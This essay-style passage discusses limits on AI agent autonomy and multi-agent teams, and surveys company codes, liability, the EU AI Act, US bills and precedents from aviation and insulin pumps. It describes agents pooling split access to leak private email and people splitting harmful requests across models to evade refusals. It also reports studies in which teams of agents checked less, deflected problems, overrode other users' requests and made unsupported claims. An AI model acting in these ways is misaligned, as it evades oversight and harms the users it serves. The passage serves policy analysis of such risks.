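Drexler's services and the agents that call narrow tools both rely on limits on each part. But a team of agents can use the access of all its members, unless somebody also restricts what passes between them. Suppose one agent can read a company's private email but can't post in public, and another can post in public but can't read the email. Neither can leak a private message alone, but they can do it together if they can send each other messages.

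Rules about which requests a system refuses have a similar weakness. A person can divide a harmful request into parts that look harmless and give each part to a different model. Each model may follow its rules even though the combined answer violates them.

A single agent's good behaviour doesn't automatically carry over to a team either. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of Claude models acted less safely on software and consulting tasks than single instances of the same models. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, where members of a group leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected the problems they found. Teams can still be tempting to use because they can also get more done, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

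Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification that the whole team could consult. These changes brought the teams back towards the standard of a single agent. That is encouraging, but it shows only that a team can be about as safe as its members. *Aligning AI Teams* also covers only Anthropic's models.

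These experiments show that testing each part separately is not enough, even when every part is the same model with the same training. But the agents were copies of a general model, not narrow services, so the results don't show that a translation program and a route planner would become dangerous when combined.

Agents that serve different people have further problems. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users' agents shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the computing budget, but for meals it worked better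 to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

This last remedy is a small access limit that software can enforce, and Drexler's approach needs this kind of restriction between services. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some further support for that approach. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and results, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Well-separated services may therefore be more efficient as well as easier to check, though companies could lose the efficiency incentive to keep them separate once agents get better at working as peers.

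### What could hold a limit against demand?

If the market doesn't preserve these limits, somebody has to impose them. The main candidates in late 2026 restrict different things:

| Measure | What it restricts | Who checks | If a rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | How Microsoft's own models behave | Microsoft | Nothing happens |
| Liability | No particular design, but harm becomes expensive | Courts, after the harm | Victims can sue if they can show who was responsible |
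| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, and the testing and documentation of general models | Developers, national authorities and the EU's AI Office | Fines or removal from the EU market |
| US bills (not yet law) | Release of dangerous models, and in one bill the pace of development | Government evaluators or independent organisations | The government could block the model |

**Company codes.** Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on its code on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the company had worked on it for five to six months. The draft forbids a model to resist correction or shutdown. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, picks out several more specific rules:

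- A model working alone must have an agreed stopping condition, and needs fresh permission to continue past it.
- It should have only the access it needs.
- It must not hide records of its actions from human auditors.
- Text that it finds in a file, on a website or in another AI's message has no authority to give it orders.
- It must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

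These limits are useful, and an outsider could test several of them. But they regulate how a model acts on its own without limiting how much it may do. A stopping condition could allow a minute of work or a month of it, and the rules Hennis describes don't restrict a model to one domain.

The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It would not apply to Microsoft's diagnosis program, which got its headline results with OpenAI's models. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Customers can also adjust the weights of some of Microsoft's models. As O'Brien and colleagues found with other safeguards, further training can undo a restriction even when nobody intends it.

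A company's own code does not bind its competitors. Suleyman acknowledged in 2025 that this creates a collective action problem, in which less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition concluded that voluntary commitments need binding federal standards behind them. The signatories campaign for regulation, but on this point the company and its critics describe the same weakness.

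A company that is liable for the harm its agent does has a reason to keep a person in charge where mistakes are expensive. This incentive works without a regulator deciding how autonomous each system should be. But it is weak against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a court can't act until the harm has happened.

Teams of agents make it harder to know whom to sue. Srinivasan (2026), a law student at Berkeley, argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent. In practice, a main agent may divide a request among specialised agents from several companies. Suppose one misreads an invoice, another approves it and a third sends the money. Each supplier can argue that its own agent did what was asked. Unless the law makes one party liable for the whole chain, splitting a system into bounded parts could weaken the incentive to make the whole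 system safe.

A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It is aimed at injury, damaged property and lost data, but many of the losses an office agent could cause, such as those from a bad contract, are purely financial.

The EU AI Act mostly regulates systems by their use. A system for a listed high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, has to meet standards of accuracy and record-keeping, and its design must let a person oversee and stop it. The Act gives developers a direct legal incentive to keep such systems narrow and advisory, because it exempts those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, as long as they don't build profiles of people. A program that sorts applications by date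 could therefore avoid most of the duties, while one that ranks the applicants could not.

For now, a developer gains little by qualifying for an exemption, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The EU AI Act's duties on general models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and foreign companies that sell in the EU must comply too. These duties make general models more expensive to develop, but the Act still lets a developer make a model as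 general and autonomous as it likes, provided it manages the risks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

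The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to an autonomy limit. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could require companies to keep a stated level of human oversight and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict one especially dangerous use of autonomy, not agents in general. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

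Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Chat models went from operating a screen to running people's email in about 18 months. A developer that neither worked nor sold in the US could ignore the law, so foreign competition would put constant pressure on any limit that slowed American companies.

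### Better precedents than expert systems

No rule ever required expert systems to stay narrow, so their history can't show whether such rules work. Passenger aviation is a better test, because regulators there have kept a limit on autonomy even though loosening it could have saved airlines money.

In the mid-twentieth century, a long-haul airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment gradually replaced the last three. In 1981 a US presidential task force accepted that new jets could fly safely with two pilots and no engineer, and airlines soon adopted the smaller crew. Autopilots have improved greatly since then, but US rules still require at least two pilots on an airline flight.

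Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The EU's aviation safety agency studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as the present arrangement. The two-pilot requirement has lasted in large part because anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to produce the evidence that it is safe. A software company that wants to remove an approval step can usually do so by changing a setting.

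Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Inspectors can count pilots, few companies build airliners, countries cooperate on standards, and pilots' unions defend the rule. A regulator could require a person to approve an AI agent's decisions, but it would be much harder to check whether that person read them. Gwern makes the same point about drivers who follow directions without thinking.

Insulin pumps are a less reassuring precedent. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar and a pump that delivers insulin. For years the two devices were separate, and the sensor was in effect a bounded tool because the patient read the number and chose the dose. In 2015 a group of patients and engineers who were tired of waiting for manufacturers published OpenAPS, a design for a small computer that read the sensor and adjusted the pump every few minutes. The FDA authorised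 the first commercial pump that adjusted insulin automatically in September 2016.

People kept building their own, partly with older pumps that had a security flaw allowing another device to control them. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after a patient received an overdose. But a randomised trial published in 2022 found that people using an open-source system spent about 14 percentage points more of their time in the healthy range than those who adjusted their pumps in the usual way. In 2023 the FDA cleared a product based on one of the home-made designs.

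The limit had been harming patients' health, so it is hard to regret that they removed it. The case is still a warning about access limits, because the FDA could control what companies sold but not what people connected at home once they had the parts. People who install OpenClaw and give it their email password are doing much the same thing.

A rule like the one for airline crews has better prospects where there are few organisations and they are already licensed or inspected. Hospitals and banks fit that description. The handful of companies that train the most capable models could fit it too, but their riskiest use of agents may be inside their own laboratories, where customers would not see it and inspectors would see it only if the law required inspections.
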